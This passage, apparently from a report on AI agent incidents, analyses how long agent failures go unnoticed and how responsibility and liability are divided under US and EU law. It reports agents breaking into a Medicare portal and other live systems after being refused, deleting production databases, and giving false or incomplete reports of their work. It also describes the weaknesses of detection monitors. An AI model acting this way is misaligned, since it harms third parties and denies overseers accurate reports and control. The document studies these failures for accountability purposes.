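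In a test where harmless-looking tools secretly deleted or overwrote files, harm occurred in 7.8% of tasks with Caper and in at least 35.3% with six existing systems. Caper wrongly blocked only 1% of matching tasks with safe tools. Caper's developers built this test, but Caper also did best on another team's set of coding tasks, with a harm rate of 6.7% compared to at least 14.8% for other systems. Caper would suit the Replit replication well, because the vanished records would show up as an effect of running the tests, provided the isolated copy included the database.

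Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in its study, far more than the testers did, but it would have allowed 116 of the 1,053. Anthropic recommends that people keep reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which is sensible if there are few enough requests to read. Its users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents but only 3% of individual requests. Plans may contain more to object to, but people evidently don't approve everything an agent proposes.

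Running a command in advance with Caper wouldn't show the damage in cases like PocketOS, where an agent deletes data on another company's servers. Caper can restore files on its own isolated copy, but it can't undo a deletion on those servers, so it blocks network access during the trial run. It would have recorded that PocketOS's agent tried to contact Railway, but not the deletion of the live database. The approver would have had to work out the danger from the same unreadable request that a colleague would have faced.

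## How long does it take to notice the harm?

Approvals and automated checks let some harmful actions through, so the damage also depends on how soon somebody notices. Moonwell's risk managers spotted the wrong price within four minutes. OpenAI took nearly two months to find out that one of its agents had broken into an Australian government portal, and the agency that ran the portal didn't know about the break-in until OpenAI wrote to it.

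### Dates for ten cases

The table shows when four events happened in each of ten cases: the first wrong action, detection, containment (when the harm stops growing) and disclosure. A cell is blank where no source gives the time. "Under test" means the developer was still training or evaluating the agent, although the outside systems it broke into were live.

| Case | Status | First wrong action | Detection | Containment | Disclosure |
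|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada (chatbot) | In use | 11 November 2022 or earlier | By February 2023 | | 2024, in the tribunal's decision |
| ICE résumés (classifier) | In use | | Mid-autumn 2025, over a month into the recruitment drive | | |
| Amazon's Cost Explorer | In use | Mid-December 2025 | | About 13 hours later | February 2026, in the press |
| Moonwell (AI's role debatable) | In use | 15 February 2026, 18:01 UTC | Within 4 minutes | Cheap loans soon after, liquidations up to five days later | |
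| Meta | In use | March 2026 | | Almost two hours after the exposure began | |
| PocketOS | In use | 24 April 2026 | | By 27 April 2026 | By 27 April 2026 |
| Snowflake (an engineer's error, no known harm) | In use | 18 June 2026 | Five days later | On the day of Wiz's report | August 2026 |
| Anthropic's test intrusions | Under test | April 2026 | Late July 2026 | Same day | 30 July 2026 |
| Medicare portal | Under test | 18 June 2026 | By 12 August 2026 | 15 September 2026 | 10 September to the agency, 24 September to the public |
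| Hugging Face | Under test | July 2026 | About a week later by OpenAI, according to unnamed sources | Before OpenAI noticed | 21 July 2026 |

Amazon, Meta and PocketOS each had an agent working on live systems. The published accounts of their incidents give the length of the outage or exposure, but not when somebody realised that an agent had caused it. The first person who needs a missing database will notice that it is gone, but finding the cause can take longer.

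More is known about agents that escaped their developers' own tests. Forrester's *Four AI Escapes Just Redefined “Responsible AI”* reports that Claude models broke into three real organisations during Anthropic's security evaluations. The earliest intrusion went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic halted all such evaluations on the day it found suspicious transcripts. The evidence about when the Hugging Face attack was noticed is weaker. According to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, people familiar with the investigation said that OpenAI noticed the attack only well after others had contained it and alerted the FBI.

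Some dates in the table are only limits. Air Canada's chatbot may have given the same wrong answer to customers before Moffatt, in which case the error lasted longer than the table shows.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased model that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models. An agent running on this model was assigned to research public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November. The agent first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in Sydney (still 18 June in the United States), it turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal where researchers look up aggregate figures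 on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance.

The portal refused some of the agent's requests, so the agent looked for another way in. OpenAI later told the agency that the agent had found a way to run instructions on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. The agent read parts of the program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, deleted data or kept its access. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI described the information as aggregate health statistics and internal file names.

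The agent had not been deployed. According to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the access happened "during internal training and evaluation". But the portal was a live government service, and its operator had never agreed to take part in a test. The intrusion therefore counts as realised harm, though the harm was small. The agent read files it had no right to read, and the government had to take the portal offline.

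After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched the records of billions of evaluation and training runs for similar behaviour and found the Medicare intrusion, which its security team had documented by 12 August. At 2.42 am on 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff saw the message about 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline at 6 pm that day.

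The flaw stayed open for 88 days after the break-in. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find out what its agent had done and at least another 29 to tell the agency, which then took five days to act. During that time, anyone else who found the flaw could have used it.

The news also moved slowly within the government. The agency rated the incident low-impact, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email. According to Information Age, the agency's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing "without mutual agreement". Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 24 September, two weeks after the email.

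Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he agreed with a suggestion that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. He said OpenAI had waited to understand more of the facts. This is a poor reason for a four-week delay. The agency verified the flaw itself, so a short warning in August would have let it close the portal about a month earlier. Kwon conceded that it is better to inform people "even with partial information".

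The hearing also produced an example of faster detection. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI now monitors models in training in real time, and that an alarm goes off if one contacts the internet in a way it shouldn't. Kwon said this had enabled the company to warn New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. This is OpenAI's own account, and it is unclear whether the 48 hours began with the hack or with the alarm, but two days is still much shorter than twelve weeks.

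OpenAI was still working through its older records in October. It had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide and was spending over US$500,000 a day to have its models search about 50 petabytes of data. The search went back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). In September, the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had called the agents' contacts with three other Australian sites "entirely normal", but by the hearing OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five government websites, some of it non-public.

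Wang and colleagues at Texas A&M included the case in their offline replications. The five current models they tested entered the restricted area of a simulated portal in 14 of 15 sessions, and in none of the 30 control sessions. Those models used a sign-in saved in the browser, whereas OpenAI's email describes a way in that needed no account. The replication shows that current models readily go past a limit when a saved sign-in is available, but it is weaker evidence of whether they would look for a flaw in a server.

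Australia may now set a deadline for such reports. On 10 November, the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. It will require AI companies to report breaches, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, and it plans to introduce a bill in 2027. The recommendation is only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a post on a blog that follows such incidents. The EU already requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents within 15 days and the most severe within two, according to Fortune (2026).

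If a 15-day reporting limit had applied to the Medicare case from 12 August, it would have expired on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI's email. It would not have shortened the 54 days before 12 August, because the harm had not yet been noticed.

### Why some failures stay hidden

PocketOS's deletion stopped a service, so the rental firms could tell something was wrong without any monitoring. The Medicare portal kept working normally, so nobody had a reason to look for a problem. A misclassified record doesn't cause an outage either, which is partly why ICE's error lasted more than a month.

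How quickly harm is noticed also depends on whether the injured party can see it. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed the intrusion. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's signals intelligence agency, described an incident that is even harder for the victim to detect. A user's agent achieved what the user wanted by removing another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the agent couldn't undo it. The other customer would notice only that her turn hadn't come, and she would have expected to wait anyway.

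A deployer may learn about a failure from the agent itself, but only if the agent notices the failure and reports it truthfully. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) tested whether agents notice failures by making their tools fail in different ways. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91% of trials when a tool returned an explicit error, but in only 59% when it silently returned corrupted data. The 59% may overstate how often they detected the corruption, because they also objected in 27% of trials in which the tool had worked correctly. When they didn't object to corrupted data, they used the wrong value in later steps.

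Agents' reports can't be assumed truthful either. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave false or incomplete reports in the Texas A&M replications. A model can also turn an error into false news without trying to hide anything. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal-assistant system in which a logging fault saved an error page in place of industry news. The model wrote an analysis of a nonexistent "Hugging Face platform crisis", and the system sent it to the user as a routine digest. An empty message would have made the user suspicious, but the well-written digest made it look as if everything was working.

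Comparing the output with the truth is the most dependable way to find a quiet failure. Moonwell's risk managers could do this in minutes because the market price of cbETH was public. At the VA, the correct contract values were in public databases, but the script never checked them.

Automatic monitoring without such a comparison catches some failures quickly but misses others, according to *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026). A check on whether the agent had finished its task caught all seven cases in which an agent silently gave up. Another check, which compared each tool result with the form that the tool normally returns, raised no false alarms in 1,825 healthy runs and caught 46% of the cases in which the researcher had corrupted the agent's information. Of the 218 cases it caught, it detected 215 within one step. More time would not have helped with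 the other 54%, because a wrong value that looks plausible passes every check of its form. Dubey concludes that finding such a value requires an outside reference.

Performance statistics can miss failures in the same way. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) cites a study by Pandey of seven kinds of failure in working agent systems. No standard metric detected more than two of them. In one system, accuracy stayed between 86% and 88% over five rounds of evaluation while the variety of its answers fell to less than a sixth of its initial level.

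### What a monthly sample can find

Companies often compare records with the truth by checking a random sample. The arithmetic shows how long this can take. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an agent classifies 200,000 records a month and gets 0.5% of them wrong, which is 1,000 a month. At the end of each month, an employee draws 50 of that month's records at random and compares each with the original document. The chance that at least one of them is wrong is:

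1 − 0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 22%

The average number of months until the first find is 1 divided by this chance, or about 4.5. By then, about 4,500 records are wrong. A larger sample shortens the wait considerably, while a few ordinary weaknesses in the checking lengthen it:

| Monthly check | Chance of detection each month | Average time to detection | Wrong records by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 random records | 22% | 4.5 months | 4,500 |
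| 200 random records | 63% | 1.6 months | 1,600 |
| 50 random records, but the checker overlooks half of the errors | 12% | 8.5 months | 8,500 |
| 50 random records, but managers act only if one sample contains two errors | 2.6% | 38 months | 38,000 |

The last row describes a common attitude. An employee who finds one wrong record among 50 may correct it and move on, as the NHS did when it called the London patient's false diagnoses a one-off. But one error in a sample this small is worth investigating, because a fault affecting 1,000 records a month will usually appear in the sample no more than once.

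Detection times also vary widely around these averages. With 50 records a month, there is about a 5% chance that a year of monthly checks finds nothing, and the company would probably take twelve clean results as evidence that the agent works well.

Rarer errors take longer to find, but they do about the same amount of damage in the meantime. If only 0.05% of the records are wrong, detection takes about 40 months on average, by which time some 4,000 records are wrong. For rare errors, the approximate rule is:

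wrong records before detection ≈ records handled per month ÷ records checked per month

Here that is 200,000 ÷ 50 = 4,000. The result doesn't depend on the error rate, because a rarer error takes longer to find but accumulates more slowly by the same factor.

All of this assumes that the employee draws from the whole month at random, in which case it doesn't matter whether the errors cluster. If the employee saves time by taking all 50 records from one batch, clustered errors can take much longer to detect. Suppose the month's records arrive in 1,000 batches of 200, and the 1,000 errors fill five of those batches completely. The employee then has a 0.5% chance of picking a bad batch each month, so detection takes 200 months on average, or more than 16 years.

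Clustered errors can also be easier to find if a company knows where to look. An agent that misreads a rule tends to get one kind of record wrong, as with the fainting patients in the earlier example. If all 1,000 errors fall among 2,000 records of one unusual type, checking five records of that type finds at least one error 97% of the time. It therefore makes sense to check a few records of every type, even though most types will be fine.

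Errors that cluster in time are more dangerous. If the agent misclassifies 1,000 records in March and none afterwards, and each check covers only the latest month, only the March check can find the errors, and it has a 22% chance of doing so. Each sample should therefore include some older records.

### How long did failures last where someone measured it?

Few measurements seem to exist of how long agent failures go unnoticed. Wu provides one, from the personal-assistant system that made up the platform crisis. The system runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends the results to Wu, its owner. Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, 22 failures reached the live system and persisted while every automatic indicator looked normal. They went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days.

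The system had 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks, and nearly all of them passed during most of these failures. People discovered roughly 70% of the failures when they read the output and thought it looked wrong. In one case, a program looked for a file in three wrong places and ran without its filter for five days. It logged the problem, but nobody read the log. The tests passed because their author had made the same wrong assumption about where the file would be. In another case, the monitoring script had stopped running for a week.

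These figures come from one system, and its owner classified the failures together with Claude, which also helped to build the system and drafted the paper. The upper limit of 60 days may also be too low, because the system had been running only since early March and the study could not have observed a failure lasting much longer than three months.

Companies that use agents on regulated records should probably expect harm to go unnoticed for longer than it did in Wu's system. Detection there worked best when a person read the output, and someone who receives a daily digest reads at least some of it. When an agent relabels 12,000 old reports, possibly no one reads the results. Wu suggests that every incident report should state how long the failure went unnoticed and who noticed it. The cells for Amazon, Meta and PocketOS are blank where public accounts leave this information out.

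### Harm that nobody has noticed yet

Published cases make detection look faster than it is, because they can't include failures that nobody has detected yet. In a hypothetical example, ten agents start making mistakes on the same day, and their deployers discover five of the faults after one month and the other five after three years. A researcher who collects cases at the end of the first year finds only the first five, with an average lag of one month, while the average for all ten is 18.5 months.

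Published cases also leave out the quickest detections, because a company that catches a wrong refund within five minutes rarely tells anyone. This pushes the average detection time up, but those mistakes did little harm. The reason to distrust the average is that it omits the mistakes that have gone unnoticed for longest, which have had the most time to spread into other records and decisions.

A failure can become impossible to detect once the logs that recorded it are deleted. OpenAI could discover in August what its agent had done in June because it had kept the records of the run. A deployer that deletes its logs after 30 days could have made the same search in August and found nothing. Anthropic's earliest intrusion went unnoticed for three months, which Forrester points out is longer than many companies keep their logs.

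## Who is held responsible?

Courts have ruled on very few of these failures. Air Canada had to compensate Jake Moffatt for its chatbot's answer, but in most other cases the only public account of who was responsible comes from the company involved. Those accounts are hard to compare because several parties usually had some control over what the agent did.

### What each party controls

The deletion at PocketOS involved nearly every kind of party who could answer for an agent's mistake:

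| Party | What it controls | At PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How the model behaves when it meets a hazard | Anthropic |
| Maker of the agent product | Which tools the agent has, when it asks permission and what its requests show | Cursor |
| Operator of a connected service | What an access token allows, and whether users can undo a deletion | Railway |
| Deployer | Which systems and tokens the agent can reach, and what backups exist | PocketOS |
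| Person who set the task | The instructions, and often the approvals along the way | Crane, the founder |
| Reviewer | Whether a change goes ahead | Nobody |

Either a 48-hour delay at Railway or a more cautious model would have been enough to save the bookings. Since several parties could each have prevented the entire loss, proving that one was at fault doesn't clear the others.

The employee and the reviewer usually have the least control. An engineer can word her instructions carefully and read the agent's requests, but she rarely decides how the product displays a request or how many she has to answer in an hour.

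Sometimes one company has almost every role. Amazon made Kiro, ran the cloud service that the tool damaged and employed the engineer who was using Kiro. Whether the cause was "user error" or "AI error" matters for Kiro's reputation, but Amazon was responsible to its customers either way.

### How companies explained their own incidents

After the data exposure at Meta, a spokesperson stressed that the agent had only answered a question. The spokesperson said the incident would not have happened if the engineer who followed the advice had "known better, or did other checks", according to the technology news site Futurism. Internally, Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity level.

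Other explanations were similarly selective:

| Who gave the explanation | What it blamed | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, on Kiro | An engineer's misconfigured access | Why Kiro deleted the environment |
| Meta | The colleague who followed the advice | Why the agent could post without approval |
| A doctor speaking for the NHS | A reviewer who saved the wrong draft | Why the draft was false |
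| GitHub, on Snowflake | Human error | Why, as Wiz reported, GitHub's scanner raised no alert |
| Purolea | An AI agent that never mentioned a legal requirement | The firm's own duty to know the law |
| Air Canada | The chatbot, as if it were a separate entity | The airline's control of its own website |

Four of the six blamed a person. Commercial interest explains some of this, since GitHub sells Copilot and Amazon sells Kiro. It can also lead a company to blame the AI, as it may have done when Wiz first blamed Copilot for Snowflake's flaw. Wiz's chief technology officer later told ITPro that attribution between people and AI was "becoming a bit harder to establish".

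Companies can also blame their customers. During the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agent first got into the systems of Modal, a cloud company, through an access point that a Modal customer had left open to anyone. According to *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*, advice to companies from the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, Modal's technology chief said that the platform itself had not failed and that the customer's configuration was at fault. That may well be accurate, but it covers only whether Modal's product was broken, and a customer would also want to know why it was so easy to leave such an opening.

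Replit, by contrast, changed its product after the SaaStr deletion without blaming the user for relying on a typed instruction.

### When "human error" is a fair account

It is fair to blame someone when they could have recognised the danger from the information they had and most competent colleagues would have acted differently. The DOGE employees who asked ChatGPT whether grants related to DEI were responsible for defining the term and could easily have done so, but did not. Purolea's managers failed to review their production documents, although the law required them to and no software prevented it.

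Blaming the person who approved an action is a much weaker explanation when most people would have made the same mistake. In Anthropic's study of approval requests, 86% of the testers let a clearly dangerous command through. Replacing one of them would change little, because the new person would probably approve it too.

Meta's case falls in between, because the colleague could have tested the advice but couldn't tell whether anyone else had checked it.

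The changes a company makes after an accident often reveal more than its explanation. Amazon blamed user error for an outage but then introduced mandatory peer review for production access, which suggests that it didn't expect training alone to prevent another. A sensible company may add a safeguard after any accident, though, so adding one isn't an admission of fault. American courts generally refuse to treat later repairs as proof of negligence, partly because companies might otherwise delay them.

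Blaming an employee also does little to reduce what a company owes. Employers are generally liable for mistakes their staff make at work, so a customer who lost money through an engineer's error can usually still claim from the company.

### The deployer answers for its own service

The tribunal in Moffatt's case treated the chatbot as part of Air Canada's website. A small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, but this one rests on the ordinary principle that a company must take reasonable care to give customers accurate information, whatever produces it. The FDA similarly held the drug maker Purolea responsible for checking the output of the AI it used.

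Under this approach, the injured customer usually has to prove that the company was careless. California's general rule, as summarised in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of "ordinary care or skill". Carelessness is harder to judge when an agent caused the injury. A pre-vote analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025), warned that autonomous systems can behave in ways that developers and deployers don't foresee. Courts might then struggle to apply rules that depend on what a defendant could have foreseen.

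The resulting law, AB 316, has applied since 1 January 2026. It bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

Suppose a storage company in Sacramento lets an agent manage its rentals, and the agent wrongly marks a unit as abandoned and auctions a customer's furniture. In court, the company can't defend itself by saying the agent acted on its own. It can argue that nobody could have foreseen the mistake, or that the agent's maker was partly at fault. The customer must still show that the company was careless, for instance because nobody checked the list before the auction.

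The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted", which seems right. It would have changed few of the incidents above, because most of the companies blamed people. Companies can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, but that argument should get weaker with every published incident. After SaaStr and PocketOS, a company can hardly claim that it had no reason to expect an agent to delete a live database.

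### What the new EU product rules cover

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products and expressly counts software as a product. The injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive covers products first sold or put into service after 8 December 2026. Member states had to write it into national law by 9 December, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024).

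Suppose a record-keeping agent in Lyon leaves a patient's penicillin allergy out of her chart. An assistant at the practice files the entry without reading it, and the patient is later given penicillin and hospitalized. She could claim compensation from the agent's maker. A court would presume a defect if she showed that an obvious malfunction in ordinary use had caused the damage. It could also presume a defect if one was likely but the case was too technically complex for her to prove it. The maker could try to rebut either presumption.

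The maker could not reduce what it owed her by pointing to the assistant, because a third party's mistake doesn't lower the manufacturer's liability. This is nearly the reverse of the NHS account, in which the reviewer's slip was the whole explanation. (The London case falls outside the directive, since Britain has left the EU.)

The directive also bars the maker from limiting its liability to the injured person by contract. The maker couldn't avoid liability by arguing that the defect arose only with a later update if it controlled that update. It would avoid liability if it proved that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. If the maker is outside the EU, the patient can claim from its importer or authorised representative.

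But the directive covers only certain kinds of damage, and only people can claim, not companies. Applied to losses like those described earlier, and assuming that EU law governed them, it would have these results:

| Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
| A patient's injury after a wrong entry in her chart | Yes |
| Private documents that an agent deletes from a home computer | Yes |
| A small firm's customer database | No, because the data are for professional use |
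| An overpaid air fare | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| A rental customer's missing booking | No, for the same reason |

Most of the documented harm from agents is in the last three rows. The customers and companies in those rows still depend on contract law or on proof of carelessness.

The directive also targets manufacturers, and a deployer that only uses an agent isn't one. A deployer can become one by developing an agent for its own use, by putting its name on the agent as if it were the maker, or by substantially modifying the agent and then putting it into service. It's unclear which changes to an agent count as substantial. Connecting a booking agent to a payment system might qualify if the maker hadn't foreseen the connection and it made the agent more dangerous.

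### Deployers' duties under the AI Act

The AI Act mainly covers preventing and reporting harm, not compensating for it. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. A tool that sorted applicants' résumés in the EU, as ICE's did in the United States, would probably be high-risk, but a coding agent like Kiro or a chatbot that explains air fares usually would not be.

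Deployers of high-risk systems must follow the maker's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor its operation. They must also keep logs for at least six months and tell the provider and the authorities about incidents, as the European Commission's *Article 26* summarises. ("Provider" is the Act's term for roughly what is called the developer here.)

The provider then has to report serious incidents to the authorities. *Article 73*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets a deadline of 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident, 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days for the most widespread or disruptive cases. A provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. If a deployer can't reach the provider, the deployer has to report the incident itself, according to the Act's text on the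 law firm Mishcon de Reya's website.

For now, almost nobody has to meet these deadlines. In July 2026, the European Union postponed the rules that define high-risk systems and set the deployers' duties:

| Type of high-risk system | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Separate systems for uses such as hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

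The article on reporting serious incidents formally took effect in August 2026, but it applies only to providers of high-risk systems. The rules that classify a system as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so the article has little practical effect before then.

Older systems get even more time. If a bank starts using a credit-scoring agent in November 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to it only after a significant change to its design. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make such systems comply. A company could therefore avoid the duties for years by buying an agent early and changing it little, although agents usually change often.

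The guidance on reporting was also late. The Act called for it by 2 August 2025, but the European Commission published only a draft, on 26 September (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The consultation on the draft closed in November (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission closes consultation on draft guidance on Article 73*, 2025). In the draft, the European Commission (2025) wrote that reporting should hold providers and, to a certain extent, users accountable.

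The delay also weakens the product rules. A court must presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. A claimant can't use the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to trigger this presumption until those requirements apply.

### Why laws on frontier developers miss most failures

California's SB 53 requires developers of the largest AI models to publish safety protocols and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to *California Tech Legislation Roundup*, a summary by the privacy organisation EPIC. Such laws are meant to address rare disasters that a powerful model could cause almost anywhere, so they regulate the few companies that build these models.

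By contrast, ordinary production failures, like the dental practice's lost appointments, usually happen at a deployer, and they cause too little damage to count as critical incidents.

The model may also have worked much as its developer expected, for example by running tests that the deployer had connected to the wrong database. A safety protocol for the model can't list every such mistake. The break-ins by OpenAI's test agents are much closer to what these laws address.

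### How contracts and insurance move the loss

A contract between a deployer and an agent's maker can decide who finally bears a loss, but it can't take away the rights of a customer who never signed it. Suppose that a hotel chain pays €2,000 a month for a booking agent. The contract limits the maker's liability to the fees for the past twelve months, a common kind of clause in software contracts. The agent cancels 400 valid bookings, and rehousing the guests costs €150,000. Even if the maker accepts all the blame, the most the chain can recover is:

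12 × €2,000 = €24,000

The chain bears the other €126,000. Letting the agent do more raises the possible loss but not the cap, which depends on the agent's price. A deployer that gives a cheap agent access to every booking therefore bears most of the risk.

EU law allows one similar arrangement between companies. If a manufacturer builds a small company's software into its product, the two can agree that the manufacturer won't try to recover compensation from the small company. The injured person can still claim full compensation. The rule helps start-ups sell components to large manufacturers, but it also means the company that made the faulty part may pay nothing.

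Contracts can also require suppliers to warn customers about incidents. Lowenstein Sandler advises companies to ask their cloud and AI suppliers whether the supplier must give notice when an incident that began elsewhere reaches the customer's systems. Such a clause could have helped a customer of a shared platform in July, but not Services Australia, which had no contract with OpenAI covering the agent's visit and received an email only weeks later.

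Insurance might cover the hotel chain's €126,000 loss, depending on the wording of its policy. If the policy excluded losses "arising from the use of artificial intelligence", the insurer would probably refuse to pay for the cancelled bookings. But if the agent only recommended the cancellations and an employee carried them out, the chain could argue that the employee caused the loss. The exclusion would therefore give the chain a financial reason to call the failure human error and the insurer a reason to blame the agent. A policy that covered both employees' mistakes and the agent's actions would prevent this dispute.

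Lowenstein Sandler expects insurers and courts to ask which system acted, under whose authority and with what permissions, and whether the company can reconstruct the sequence of events.

### The evidence that accountability needs

A useful log records each action as the agent takes it: the exact request, the time, the login or token used, the person the agent was working for and the result. For PocketOS, such a log would contain the deletion request, the token from the unrelated file and Railway's reply. The log should be stored where the agent can't change it.

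Shared logins make it harder to work out who is responsible. If an agent uses an engineer's login, the cloud provider's log may list her name for both her own commands and the agent's. An investigator then can't tell whether she or the agent sent a deletion command. Giving the agent its own login solves this and lets the company give it fewer permissions than the engineer has.

An approval record should include what the reviewer saw and how long they had it open, as well as their name and the approval itself. If the screen displayed only a string of letters and digits, the approval is weak evidence that the reviewer agreed to delete a live database. If the reviewer approved 200 requests in ten minutes, or one every three seconds, the company knew or should have known that nobody was reading them.

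Labels on code should identify who wrote each line, which Snowflake's co-author label didn't do. Even perfect labels wouldn't show that a chatbot suggested a line if an engineer typed it herself. A record of prompts and suggestions would help, but programmers may reasonably object to having everything they type stored.

Companies also have to keep the evidence long enough. The AI Act's minimum for logs is six months. In the earlier example, an agent got 0.5% of its records wrong, and an employee checked 50 random records a month. The chance that six monthly checks find nothing is:

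0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 22%

By then, the company may start deleting the logs of the first errors. If the employee overlooks half of the errors, the chance rises to about 47%. Under the EU's product rules, an injured person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable, normally up to a limit of ten years. A company that deletes its logs after six months could lose the records that would have cleared it.

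The company could also benefit from deleting its logs. Under the product directive, a court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. Read literally, this doesn't cover logs that the company deleted before anyone complained, although the claimant might still be able to rely on the presumption for technically complex cases.

A retention policy isn't enough either. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article for privacy professionals, most mid-sized companies have one but often can't prove that it covers the AI systems in question and that someone knows how to retrieve the logs.

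Repairs can also destroy evidence. After a serious incident, the AI Act requires a provider to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. Other companies could sensibly save a copy of the agent's instructions, settings and model version before they fix anything.

### Should the deployer pay for everything?

Under strict liability, a party pays for the harm even if it was careful. If deployers were strictly liable, customers would not have to prove what went wrong inside an agent. An airline passenger, for example, knows which airline she dealt with but may never learn which model answered her. The deployer also decides what the agent can access and earns or saves money by using it.

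The evidence on causes supports this argument. Most of the real-world harm that Wang and colleagues at Texas A&M collected came from ordinary hazards, not attackers. Deployers can often remove such hazards, and a company that pays for every failure has a strong reason to do so.

The team's replications support sharing the cost with developers. When a hazard was present, some models did harm almost twice as often as others. A deployer can't retrain a model and can choose a safer one only if it knows these rates, which vendors rarely publish in a form that a dental practice could use.

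Some faults are also much cheaper for the developer to fix than for all its customers to work around. Suppose 10,000 small firms use the same agent, and one fault in it costs each firm €300 a year on average, or €3 million in total. The developer could fix the fault for €500,000. Each firm could work around it for €1,000 a year, but none will, because that costs more than the fault. If the firms bear all the losses, the developer's only reason to fix the fault is the risk of losing sales. If the developer has to pay a third of the losses, the repair pays for itself within a year.

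Developers can fairly reply that they would be paying for their customers' decisions. Anthropic, for example, didn't know that PocketOS had left a powerful token in a file. If developers had to cover every such loss, they would probably raise prices for careful customers too, or forbid useful kinds of access.

The best arrangement is probably to let the customer claim from the deployer without proving carelessness, and to let the deployer recover part of the money from the developer when the product was at fault. The cap in the hotel chain's contract would largely prevent that recovery, so the law would have to limit such caps, at least for small deployers that can't negotiate. A customer should also be able to claim directly from the developer if the deployer has gone bankrupt. The EU's product rules already work similarly among manufacturers. The injured person can demand the full amount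 from any liable company, and that company can then seek a share from the others under national law. Extending these rules to deployers and to financial losses would cover far more of the harm that agents have done. It would also raise the price of agents, and some small firms might do without them.
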